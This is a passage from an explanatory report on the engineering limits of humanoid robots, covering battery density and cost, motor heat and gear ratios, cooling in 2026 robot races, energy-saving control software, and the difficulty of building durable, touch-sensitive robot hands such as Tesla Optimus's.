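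The battery has not reached customers either. XPeng had planned to start mass-producing its IRON robot by the end of 2026, but Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that production will now start in January 2027 and that the robots will work first in XPeng's own stores. XPeng says IRON can work for an hour and a half after 20 minutes of charging.

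In January 2026 TrendForce listed IRON, GAC's GoMate and EngineAI's T800 as humanoids with solid-state batteries and running times of more than four hours. For IRON, this could only have been true of prototypes. The running times are also unremarkable, since Figure advertises five hours and Boston Dynamics four. TrendForce says that most humanoids still use liquid lithium-ion cells, mainly nickel-rich ones, with LFP in service robots that don't need to run for long.

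QuantumScape, an American developer of solid-state cells, has published better measurements, though not from a robot. Joule Post's *QuantumScape Osprey Solid-State Battery Reaches 1,000 Cycles at 1 Atmosphere* (2026) reports that its newest cells kept about 80% of their capacity after 1,000 full charges at ordinary air pressure. The pressure matters because sulphide cells have usually needed heavy clamps to hold their layers together. The five-minute charge is less practical because it took place at 80°C. The energy density of 1,100 watt-hours per litre is a projection, and the highest QuantumScape has measured is 844, in an earlier cell that contains some liquid.

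A battery that lasts 1,000 charges is good enough for a car, which might need one or two charges a week. Digit 5's planned schedule of about 13 charges a day would use up 1,000 in 11 weeks. Robots will need cells that last for many more cycles, or packs cheap enough to replace often.

### Price or density?

The research firm BloombergNEF published its yearly survey of battery prices on 1 December 2026. The average pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour, 5% more than a year earlier and only the second rise since the survey began in 2010 (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). After inflation, the price was still 92% below its 2010 level (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026), an average fall of nearly 15% a year. Ziegler and Trancik found that cell prices fell 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, so the long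 decline has not slowed much.

The 2026 rise came mostly from policy and demand. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) reports that China cut its export tax rebate on batteries in April and began taxing them in September, while unexpectedly strong demand for grid storage tightened the supply of LFP cells. Tariffs helped raise North American prices by 16%, to $145, compared with $88 in China. BloombergNEF expects the average to fall in 2027, but its forecasts can be wrong. A year earlier, it had expected $105 for 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

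At the average price, a 2-kilowatt-hour robot pack would cost $234. Robot makers almost certainly pay more. BloombergNEF weights its average by capacity, so car and grid batteries dominate it. Every pack needs a controller, sensors, connectors and safety tests, whatever its size. If those cost $100, they add $50 per kilowatt-hour to a robot's pack and less than $2 per kilowatt-hour to the average car's. High-power cells also need more foil, separator and coating work per unit of energy, and robot packs are custom-designed and made in small numbers. Batteries for electric buses and commercial vehicles, which also sell in smaller numbers than car batteries, cost $207 per kilowatt-hour outside China, almost twice the world average for electric cars. At that price, the robot's pack would cost $414.

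Cheaper batteries would barely change what a robot costs. Even if a battery pack cost $1,000, more than four times the $234 it would cost at the average rate, it would be about 3% of the price of a $30,000 robot. If the pack lasts 1,000 charges of two hours each, it costs 50 cents per working hour at $1,000 and 12 cents at $234.

Denser batteries would be worth far more. If a robot runs for two hours and charges for one, doubling its running time without lengthening the charge cuts the number of robots needed per post from 1.5 to 1.25, which saves $7,500 per post at $30,000 a robot. A buyer who can't swap packs could sensibly pay many times today's price for cells that store twice as much. But most of the battery industry has little reason to make them, because grid storage doesn't need light cells and many car makers have chosen cheaper LFP cells over denser nickel ones.

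Energy density is therefore the limit, but it matters most where a robot cannot return to a charger. Indoors, a spare pack costing a few hundred dollars gives most of the benefit of a denser one. Outdoors, the 60-kilogram robot with a 10-kilogram pack could walk about 12 kilometres on one charge. With cells of 500 Wh/kg, it could walk about 22 kilometres if the cells could supply enough power.

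## How good are electric joints compared with muscle?

Robots could also do more with their existing batteries by wasting less energy. Much of the waste happens in the joints, where motors turn current into heat. This heat also limits how hard a robot can work, because a joint that gets too hot has to ease off or stop.

Electric motors beat muscle on several measures. A good one can turn more than 80% of its electricity into movement, which makes it over three times as efficient as muscle. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* that robot actuators already exceed muscle in peak torque and in power per kilogram. Even so, the winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in 2025, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, which most amateur runners would beat.

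### Heat from standing still

A motor produces torque by passing current through copper windings in a magnetic field. Torque is proportional to current, but the heat produced in the windings, called copper loss, grows with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat.

The motor constant measures how much torque a motor produces for a given amount of heat. Its unit is newton-metres per square root of a watt (N·m/√W). A motor with a constant of 0.6 gives off 1 watt of heat to produce 0.6 N·m, 4 watts for 1.2 N·m and 100 watts for 6 N·m. Larger motors have higher constants because they hold more copper and magnet.

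With a 9:1 gear, the motor has to produce only a ninth of the joint's torque, ignoring friction, so

copper loss = (joint torque ÷ (gear ratio × motor constant))²

Suppose a 70-kilogram robot stands with bent knees, each 17.5 centimetres in front of the line along which the leg carries the load. Each leg supports half the robot's weight, or 343 newtons, so each knee must hold 60 N·m. With a 9:1 gear and a motor constant of 0.6, the copper loss in each knee is (60 ÷ 5.4)², or about 123 watts. Together the knees waste 247 watts while the robot does no mechanical work, which is more than the 200 watts of fixed power in the earlier running-time example.

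Straight legs avoid most of this loss because they carry the weight like pillars, which is why the wheeled-foot humanoid X2-N drew less power when it rolled with straight knees. People stand with straight legs for the same reason, since muscle also burns energy while it holds a load still. Brakes can hold a motor's shaft without current, and factory arms use them for this, but they help less in a robot's legs, which have to keep adjusting to stay balanced.

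An 18:1 gear may be an easier solution. It halves the torque the motor must produce, which by the formula cuts the loss in each knee from 123 watts to 31.

### The price of a higher gear

The spinning part of a motor, the rotor, has inertia, meaning it resists changes in speed. A gear multiplies the rotor inertia felt at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. With an 18:1 gear, the rotor has to change speed 18 times as much as the joint does, and the gear multiplies the torque needed for that change another 18 times. Going from 9:1 to 18:1 therefore quadruples the rotor inertia felt at the joint.

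The next table shows the effect on a knee, assuming a rotor inertia of 0.0002 kg·m², a top motor speed of 3,000 turns a minute and a foot 40 centimetres below the joint.

| Gear ratio | Heat while holding 60 N·m | Extra mass felt at the foot | Top joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 123 W | 0.1 kg | 2,000° per second |
| 18:1 | 31 W | 0.4 kg | 1,000° per second |
| 100:1 | 1 W | 12.5 kg | 180° per second |

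A 100:1 gear almost eliminates the heat, but the foot then hits the ground as if it carried an extra 12.5 kilograms, and the gear teeth have to absorb much of that shock. The joint is also too slow for ordinary walking, in which a person's knee reaches roughly 350 degrees per second.

High gear ratios also make a joint less backdrivable, meaning harder for an outside force to turn. A backdrivable leg gives way a little when it meets an unexpected step, and a backdrivable arm does less harm if it bumps into someone. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) write in *HuMam* that high gear ratios and poor backdrivability are part of the reason it is dangerous to let full-sized humanoids learn by trial and error.

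The saving in heat also disappears when a limb moves fast. To swing a leg, the motor must accelerate both the leg and its own rotor:

motor torque = joint acceleration × (gear ratio × rotor inertia + leg inertia ÷ gear ratio)

A higher gear ratio reduces the torque the motor needs to accelerate the leg but increases the torque it needs to accelerate its own rotor. If the lower leg has an inertia of 0.35 kg·m² about the knee, the two torques are equal at a ratio of about 42:1, where their total is lowest. The motor needs almost exactly the same total torque at 18:1 as at 100:1, although the 100:1 gear was 31 times better at holding still. The best ratio therefore depends on whether the robot mostly stands and lifts or mostly runs.

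Muscle has no rotor, so it largely avoids this problem. It pulls hard over a short distance, and the skeleton turns that into a long, fast movement, the opposite of what a geared motor does. The biceps, for example, attaches a few centimetres from the elbow, while the hand is about 35 centimetres away. Tendons also stretch on landing and return much of the energy at push-off.

### Five ways to gear a joint

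Robot makers choose among several kinds of reducer. The values in this table are typical for the type, and individual products vary.

| Type | How it works | Usual ratio | Efficiency | Shock tolerance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring | 3:1 to 10:1 per stage | 95–98% per stage | Good | Low for one stage, higher when stacked |
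| Cycloidal | An off-centre disc rolls inside a ring of pins or lobes | 10:1 to 100:1 | 85–93% | Very good | High |
| Strain wave | A thin, flexible steel cup meshes with a rigid ring at two opposite points | 50:1 to 160:1 | 65–85% | Poor | Very low |
| Low-ratio drive | A wide motor with a single small planetary stage | 6:1 to 10:1 | 90–97% | Very good | Light gear, heavy motor |
| Roller screw | Threaded rollers turn rotation into a straight push | Set by the thread and lever | 75–90% | Fair | Low for its force |

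Strain wave gears have almost no play between their teeth, so they position precisely, and factory arms have used them for decades. But their flexible cup bends twice in every turn of the motor and can crack or skip teeth under a sudden blow. Cycloidal gears withstand blows better because many lobes share the load. A roller screw pushes on a lever, much as a muscle pulls on a bone, and suits knees and ankles, which need a lot of force in a narrow space.

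A running leg absorbs energy on landing and returns it at push-off. If the motor recovers that energy electrically, the energy passes through the gear twice. A gear with 90% efficiency therefore preserves 81% of it, while one with 70% efficiency preserves 49%, before any losses in the motor.

Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, published unusually detailed measurements of a cycloidal gear. Their robot is 0.8 metres tall, weighs 16 kilograms and costs under $5,000 in parts, largely because an ordinary desktop 3D printer can make its plastic gearboxes. They ran an actuator against a second one that held the speed constant, and measured the torque with two load cells. The gearbox transmitted about 90% of the mechanical power in most conditions, but less at high torque and high speed, which they attributed to heat. They tested only their own cycloidal design,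 so the result is not direct evidence about the other gear types.

The plastic joint also twists by about 1.8 degrees under 10 N·m, which moves the end of a half-metre limb by 1.6 centimetres. A similar printed gear in a plastic reinforced with carbon fibre was more than four times as stiff. Metal gears would be stiffer still, but this joint's efficiency is already close to what a buyer would expect from a metal cycloidal gear.

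### Why heat limits long work

Makers usually advertise a joint's peak torque, which it can produce for a few seconds. The magnets, gear teeth or drive electronics limit peak torque. The continuous torque, which the joint can hold all day, is much lower and depends on how fast the motor can get rid of heat.

Suppose the motor in the 9:1 joint needs 300 joules to warm by one degree, loses one watt to the surrounding air for each degree it is hotter than the room, and can run at most 80 degrees above room temperature. At that limit it sheds 80 watts, which allows the joint a continuous torque of 48 N·m. At 60 N·m the motor produces 123 watts of heat and goes from room temperature to the limit in about five minutes. At 145 N·m, three times the continuous torque, it gets there in about 35 seconds.

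The actuator in the open-source humanoid AGILOped has a peak torque a little over twice its rated torque, so it produces nearly five times as much heat at peak torque as at rated torque.

Whether a working robot's joints overheat depends on their average heat output, so breaks help a great deal. The same 9:1 joint could hold 100 N·m for one second in every five without overheating, because it would average only 69 watts of heat. Stacking boxes gives the joints many such breaks, but holding a panel against a ceiling for ten minutes doesn't, unless the robot can use a prop, as human builders often do.

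Tao and colleagues measured this limit on BP2, a 36-kilogram four-legged robot. It ran on a treadmill at more than 10 metres per second for 86 seconds. Its most heavily loaded hip joint warmed by about 1.8°C per second, or roughly 155°C over the run. As a motor heats up, its copper resists current more and its magnets weaken, so the joint needs more current for the same torque, which heats it further. Eventually the joint has too little torque in reserve to keep the robot balanced.

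People also tire under sustained loads, often sooner than electric joints do. A person can hold a load at half of their full strength for about a minute, but can hold only around 15% of full strength for a long time. AGILOped's actuator can sustain 45% of its peak. The human body is better at cooling, since blood carries heat away from the muscles and sweat removes it from the skin. Evaporating a litre of sweat in an hour removes heat at a rate of about 670 watts.

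Liquid cooling gives a robot something similar. If it removes four times as much heat, the continuous torque doubles, because torque grows with the square root of the heat. In the example joint, torque rises from 48 N·m to 97. Cooling does not make the joint more efficient, though, and at the higher torque the motor wastes 320 watts of battery power instead of 80.

### Robots against human runners

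Racing tests the joints, the cooling and the battery together, and results have improved quickly. Only six robots finished the 2025 half-marathon in Beijing, all in more than two and a half hours, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). In April 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished a half-marathon in 50:26 while steering itself, faster than the human record of 57:20.

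Another Lightning, under remote control, was faster, finishing in 48:19, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which raised its result to about 58 minutes, so it did not win.

Robots set records at shorter distances in August 2026 at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, also held in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds and won the final a day later in 8.64, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). It also won the 400 and 1,500 metre races for large robots.

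| Distance | Best or winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Human record | Average speed, 2026 robot | Average speed, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | over 12 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

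Human runners' average speed is about a fifth lower over 1,500 metres than over 400, but Tiangong Ultra's was no lower. Tao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared BP2 with a professional sprinter, who began to slow down after 60 to 70 metres while the robot held its speed to the finish. Electric joints don't tire in a two-minute race, but they do heat up. The half-marathon robot was a third slower than the 1,500-metre one, but it was a different machine on a course with sharp turns and 100 metres of climbing.

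Teams changed batteries during the half-marathon, though China Today reports that they needed far fewer swaps than in 2025 and that one team changed its robot's pack only once. A swap took under ten seconds and did not require a restart. Support staff followed in vehicles in case a battery ran low or overheated. It is unclear how many packs the winner used, but a rough calculation suggests it would have struggled to finish on one. At 7 metres per second, a 70-kilogram robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 and 200 watts of fixed power would draw about 2,600 watts. Over 50 minutes it would use 2.2 kilowatt-hours, more than most humanoids carry.

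Cooling was at least as important. According to China Today, some teams used liquid cooling to bring the main joints down from 70–80°C to about 60°C. One of Honor's engineers told Yicai Global (*Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*, 2026) that Lightning's joint motors reach a peak torque of 400 N·m and that its pump moves more than four litres of coolant a minute. The torque is well above what a strong person's knee can produce. If the coolant is mostly water and warms by 10°C in the joints, the flow carries away about 2,800 watts, more than the whole robot in the calculation above draws.

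Honor engineer Du Xiaodi said the cooling system could also be useful in industry, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026). That seems plausible for heavy, steady work, but the system would add a pump, pipes and a radiator, each of which can leak or break.

Heat even changed how one robot ran. Tien Kung Omni, a smaller X-Humanoid robot whose name is another spelling of Tiangong, won its 400-metre final with its hands held up near its face. Han Gang, who works on the company's motion control, explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that the team had designed a human-style arm swing, but training in simulation gradually replaced it. Swinging the arms quickly loads the shoulder joints, which heats them and uses energy, so the robot could not have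 kept it up for the full 400 metres.

The copper-loss formula supports this explanation. A folded arm has much less inertia than a straight one, and the torque needed to swing it falls in proportion. Heat rises with the square of torque, so if folding cuts the inertia to a third, the heat in the shoulder motor falls to a ninth. Han added that the hips are the main concern in a half-marathon but matter much less over 100 or 400 metres. This is consistent with how motors heat, because a short race ends before they have time to warm up.

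An investor at the Games said in Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) that the results do not show what robots can do in ordinary use, because machines built and heavily tuned for the competition tend to do better in it. After the 100-metre final, the robots collapsed one after another and some left on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). A robot that fell after every job would be of little use in a warehouse, whatever the cause. Overheating may not have caused these falls, since stopping from 11 metres per second is hard even with cool motors.

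### Better parts, slower animals

In a 2024 paper in *Science Robotics*, Samuel Burden and colleagues compared robots with animals in the five systems a runner needs: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered parts matched or beat the biological ones, but whole robots lagged behind animals in agility, range and robustness. Burden and colleagues concluded that animals have the advantage because their parts work together better. A leg muscle, for example, acts as a motor, a brake and a sensor, and its tendon acts as a spring. Robot makers usually add each of these as a separate component with its own weight.

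In the 2026 results, humanoids outrun people on flat ground over every distance in the table, so speed is no longer a good example of the gap between robots and humans. Other animals are a harder test. Tao and colleagues cite a formula that predicts running speed from body mass, fitted to mammals from mice to elephants. For an animal of BP2's weight, it gives a top speed of about 60 kilometres an hour. BP2 reached 39 outdoors and 48 on a treadmill, and no other four-legged robot has run faster.

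BP2 also supports Burden and colleagues' explanation, because its speed did not come from stronger motors. It was 65% faster than HOUND, the electric robot that previously held the speed record for its type, on almost the same motor power. BP2's hind-leg motors peaked at 1,620 to 1,765 watts, while HOUND needed about 1,706 watts per motor to reach 6.5 metres per second.

The difference came from how the body moves. Tao and colleagues calculated that when a robot runs at 10 metres per second, its hip briefly needs about 250 N·m of torque as the thigh stops swinging back and starts swinging forward. That is two and a half times what the motor can produce. If the timing is right, the acceleration of the other limbs and the trunk supplies the rest. Tao and colleagues took the idea from Christiaan Huygens, who observed in 1665 that two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam fell into step. Energy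 passes between the clocks through the beam, much as it passes between a robot's limbs through the trunk. Designers normally make a robot's legs as light as possible, but BP2's designers chose the legs' weight together with the gear ratio and the gait, and gave each leg springs that store energy on landing. Several members of the team work for Mirrorme, a company that makes such robots, but the race times and speeds are easy to check.

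BP2 still starts slowly. Over the first five metres it accelerated at 2.4 metres per second squared, compared with 4.8 for the trained sprinter and 2.8 for untrained adults. This lost it almost a second to the sprinter, and it finished the 100 metres in 12.2 seconds to the sprinter's 11.2. The runners pushed off harder even though motors may beat muscle in peak torque per kilogram. Tiangong Ultra has a similar weakness. An X-Humanoid engineer says in Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) that it starts more slowly than Lightning but has a higher top speed. A lower gear ratio would produce this pattern, though the company may have other reasons for it.

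Animals are more clearly ahead in energy use. A person walks with a cost of transport of about 0.3, even counting all the food energy that muscle wastes. X2-N needed at least three times as much, counting everything drawn from its battery. The robot's small size and low speed make the comparison somewhat unfair, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it. People walk efficiently because they let their legs swing like pendulums and keep their knees nearly straight under load, so they spend very little energy holding themselves up.

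### Does size make the problem worse?

Large robots should be weaker for their size than small ones, because simply enlarging a robot raises the torque its joints need faster than the torque its motors supply. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (Oke, Carter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether real robots follow this rule.

They collected data on 50 legged robots, 30 of them two-legged. The mass of the two-legged robots grew roughly with the square of leg length, not the cube. A 30-kilogram humanoid redesigned with legs one and a half times as long would therefore weigh about 68 kilograms, compared with 101 if every dimension were scaled up equally. They suggest this is because larger motors perform better for their weight, computers don't need to grow with the body, and small robots are hard to build light.

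In the second half of their work, they simulated enlarging two very simple walking robots, with legs of 2.5 and 15 centimetres and a single motor at the hip, to leg lengths of up to 1.2 metres. The torque needed to keep walking grew in proportion to mass times leg length. If mass really grows with the square of leg length, doubling leg length takes eight times the torque, which is about what a motor twice as large in every dimension can supply. Large robots would then be at no disadvantage in walking.

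That is good news for full-sized humanoids, but the evidence is fairly thin. Leg length explains only about 59% of the variation in mass among humanoids with upper bodies, so individual designs differ widely. The simulated robots have no knees and carry nothing, and being light for its size does not help a robot lift a 20-kilogram box.

### Saving energy with software

Better control can reduce the torque the joints must produce, with no change to the hardware. Most walking robots now learn to walk by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out movements in simulation and receives a score for each attempt. To save energy, designers usually subtract a penalty for power use from the score. The penalty is hard to set, because one that is too small changes nothing and one that is too large makes the robot fall over.

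In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual energy penalty with a fixed limit on energy use and trained the robot to walk as well as possible within it. They lowered the limit in steps until the robot could no longer walk reliably. They then measured motor power on a real robot, the child-sized BRUCE, in ten runs of ten seconds for each method. At about 0.12 metres per second, BRUCE's motors used 1.75 watts with the limit, 3.9 watts with the penalty, and 9.1 watts with a more traditional controller that plans each step from a physical model.

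The robot saved energy by keeping its knees straighter, stepping more lightly and swaying less. Nobody told it to straighten its knees, but the copper-loss formula predicts that this posture saves power. The usual method used about 1.4 times as much power as the budgeted one in simulation and 2.2 times as much on the real robot. That is reassuring, because simulated gains often vanish on hardware. But BRUCE walked extremely slowly, and the figures exclude the computer and other electronics, which use the same power however the robot walks.

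HuMam tested a different change, and only in simulation, on a humanoid 1.72 metres tall and weighing 62 kilograms. Wang and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the neural network that controls the legs with one built on Mamba, a recent network design. Power while standing fell from 57 to 35 watts, and the energy needed to walk forward fell from 673 to 421 joules per metre. Dividing by the robot's weight gives a cost of transport of 0.69, down from 1.11.

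On a curved path, however, the new controller used 1,303 joules per metre, 24% more than the old one. Its average power was lower, so it must have moved more slowly. In forward walking, average torque in the leg joints fell by only 10%, which would reduce copper loss by a little under a fifth, but the reported power fell by 41%. Most of the saving must have come from something other than copper loss, and only tests on a physical robot could show how much of it would remain with real motors and gears.

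Even with these doubts, software could matter as much as batteries. The earlier example robot, which had a 10-kilogram pack and an inefficient cost of transport of 1.0, walked for two hours on a charge. If better control cut its walking power by the same percentage as it did for BRUCE, it would walk for about three and a half hours. Batteries improving at 5% a year would take more than eleven years to add as much walking time. The saving would be smaller for a robot that already walks efficiently, and Huang and colleagues have so far measured it only on a robot the size of a small child.

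## Why are hands so hard to build, and how soon do robots wear out?

Running is easier than handling objects partly because the ground stays put. Brian Machado, head of the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hand has to deal with things that slip, bend, tear and roll away, and its motors are far smaller than those in a leg.

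### Small motors, full-sized loads

Small machines are usually strong for their size, but this doesn't help a robot hand much, because a toolbox weighs the same however small the hand is.

Heat adds to the problem. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its weight to an eighth, the surface that sheds its heat to a quarter, and the torque it produces for a given amount of heat to less than a fifth. The smaller motor can continuously sustain only about an eleventh of the original torque, so it is roughly 30% weaker for its weight.

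The knee motor in the earlier example could hold about 5.3 N·m without overheating, before any gearing. A copy with every dimension cut to a quarter would hold about 0.04 N·m. Pressing with 50 newtons at a fingertip, enough to support a 5-kilogram weight, takes 4 N·m at a knuckle 8 centimetres away. The small motor would therefore need a gear ratio of about 100:1, even without friction. Real finger motors do worse, because the gap between rotor and windings can't shrink in proportion.

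A gear ratio that high causes the same trouble in a finger as in a leg. The fingertip meets an object as if it carried an extra 300 grams, which is a lot for picking up an egg. Friction in the gear also hides light touches. The robot can detect a push on the finger through the motor only when the motor's speed or current changes, and a push too weak to turn the gear backwards changes neither.

### Motors in the fingers or in the forearm

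Some makers put the motors in the fingers and palm and connect them to the joints with small gears, screws or rods. The force travels only a short way, so little of it is lost, and a technician can replace one finger without touching the others. But a finger is only about 2 centimetres wide, which limits the size of the motor, and the motor's heat builds up right next to whatever the hand is holding. The motors also add weight at the end of the arm, where it loads the shoulder most, even when the hand is empty.

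Other makers put the motors in the forearm, where they pull on thin cables, called tendons, that run through the wrist to the fingers. The forearm has room for larger motors, and their weight is closer to the elbow. Human hands work similarly, with muscles in the forearm producing most of the force of a strong grip. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a research hand from the British company Shadow Robot, has 20 motors in its forearm. The hand and forearm together weigh about 4 kilograms, more than twice as much as a person's.

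Tendons bring friction and wear. A tendon that passes 1 centimetre from the centre of the knuckle has to pull with 400 newtons to produce 4 N·m. It rubs wherever it bends around a guide, and the loss depends on the total angle of the bends:

force at the finger = force at the motor × e^(−friction coefficient × total bend in radians)

If the wrist bends 45 degrees and two finger joints bend 90 degrees each, the bends total 225 degrees, or 3.9 radians. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, only about two-thirds of the motor's pull reaches the finger. Friction reverses when the finger opens, so the motor's pull is a poor measure of how hard the finger is pressing. Pulleys with bearings reduce the loss, but they take up space.

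Repeated bending also damages the cable. A steel cable that keeps running over a small pulley breaks strand by strand. Strong plastic fibres survive tighter bends but slowly stretch under load, so the fingers drift out of position until someone adjusts them. A hand that grasps something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes about 2.6 million times a year.

Tesla's Optimus uses tendons, according to 尝鲜派's *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (2026). The company showed its third-generation hand in February 2026. For this hand, New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) lists 22 degrees of freedom (independent directions in which its joints can move), twice as many as the previous hand. The tracker also lists 50 actuators in total.

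The next table compares that hand with a human hand and a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that slide together and apart. The human figures for movement and grip are typical adult values.

| | Human hand | Optimus, third generation | Parallel-jaw gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | about 21, without the wrist | 22 | 1 |
| Grip strength | about 300–500 N | unknown | a few newtons to several thousand |
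| Touch sensing | about 17,000 receptors | "sensing glove" in development | often none |
| Response to wear | skin heals | someone replaces parts | someone replaces the pads |

The most complex robot hands have as many joints as human hands. Strength is harder to compare. Four fingers like the one calculated above would press with 200 newtons at their tips. A person's full grip is stronger, partly because much of the force comes from the parts of the fingers nearer the palm, where the lever is shorter. Industrial grippers can easily exceed human strength, so the difficulty is combining strength with many joints in a hand-sized device.

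### Is touch the missing part?

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that humanoids will not become dexterous without a far better sense of touch. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors that measure stretch and force.

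To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

The second half of Brooks's argument is about training. AI learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings, and engineers already knew how to record sound and light so that people could make sense of them later. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back. When Brooks wrote the essay in 2025, Figure and Tesla were training robots on videos of people working, which contain no touch data. He believes the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

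Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has tried to fill the gap. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 centimetres from their own, and moves the robot's fingers by moving theirs. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. The recordings link finger movements to the robot hand's touch readings, although Brooks considers this far from a full record of human touch.

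Brooks is a pioneer of commercial robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. The evidence also supports a weaker conclusion than his. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, which suggests that someone who already has a skill can manage with much less touch, but more slowly. She had learned to light matches with a working sense of touch, so the test is only weak evidence of how hard the skill would be to learn without one.

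Skilled work is possible with simple grippers and little or no sense of touch. Surgeons have used the da Vinci surgical robot for more than two decades to cut and stitch tissue with small two-jawed instruments. For most of that time, they could not feel how hard they were pressing and had to judge it by eye. Amputees who farm and weld with split hooks do something similar. A roboticist told Scientific American that a robot spreading peanut butter on bread can judge force by watching the knife crush the bread and its own rubber fingers bend. The roboticist said this worked much better than expected.

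Brooks describes how widely industry relies on simple grippers. Parallel jaws, which date from the 1960s, are still the most common robot hand, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are common in packing, and they have developed together with soft parcel packaging because suction grabs such packages faster. Robots can therefore do precise and useful work without human-like hands, but the work often has to change to suit the gripper, which takes away much of the reason for building a humanoid.

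Some jobs are hard to do with that approach. Brooks gives two examples from his colleague Benjie Holson, who suggested an Olympics for humanoids: hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. A gripper might manage the shirt, but cameras see poorly inside a sleeve, and touch would help most there.

For a forecast that assumes very capable AI, the training problem matters less than whether anyone can build a fingertip that has good enough sensors and survives daily use. Adding sensors makes the hand more capable, but it also puts more wiring and delicate parts where the hand rubs against objects and wears most.

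### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla has tried to mass-produce a complicated hand sooner and on a larger scale than most companies. In 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that a thousand or more Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by 2025, according to Futurism's *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (2026). In January 2025 he raised the forecast to about 10,000 robots built that year. Instead, problems with the hands forced Tesla to pause production, according to DragonSlayer101's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*. In January 2026 Musk admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work in a factory.

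In May 2026 Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars and began converting their production line in Fremont, California. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, still listed its two Optimus factories, in California and Texas, as under construction. Tesla planned to use the first robots to collect training data at what it calls the Optimus Academy.

In September, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that production had grown roughly tenfold in a few months, and that Tesla was struggling with the hands, its automated equipment and its suppliers. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and that managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year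 and eventually 20,000. If several hundred means 300, Tesla would build about 15,600 a year at that rate, nearly as many humanoids as Epoch AI estimates the whole industry built in 2025.

Tesla kept most of these robots for its own testing and training. Those in its factories did specific, pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas. Parts arrived on the assembly line out of alignment, and suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which must first pass stricter durability tests.

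The hands were hard to assemble reliably and hard to make durable. Futurism reports that Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that would hold the touch sensors instead of the hand itself, and that a technician could swap quickly. This is a sensible response to wear because a worn glove, like a worn car tyre, could be replaced cheaply and quickly. The joints and tendons beneath it would still need to last much longer than the glove.

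Musk confirmed much of this on 21 October, during Tesla's call with investors about its third-quarter results. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk expected to deliver robots to outside companies around the end of 2027. Tesla first had to improve the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure it didn't wear out after a month. An Optimus engineer said that the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware and that custom gears were also a reliability concern. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant rubbing, because a robot's skin can't heal.

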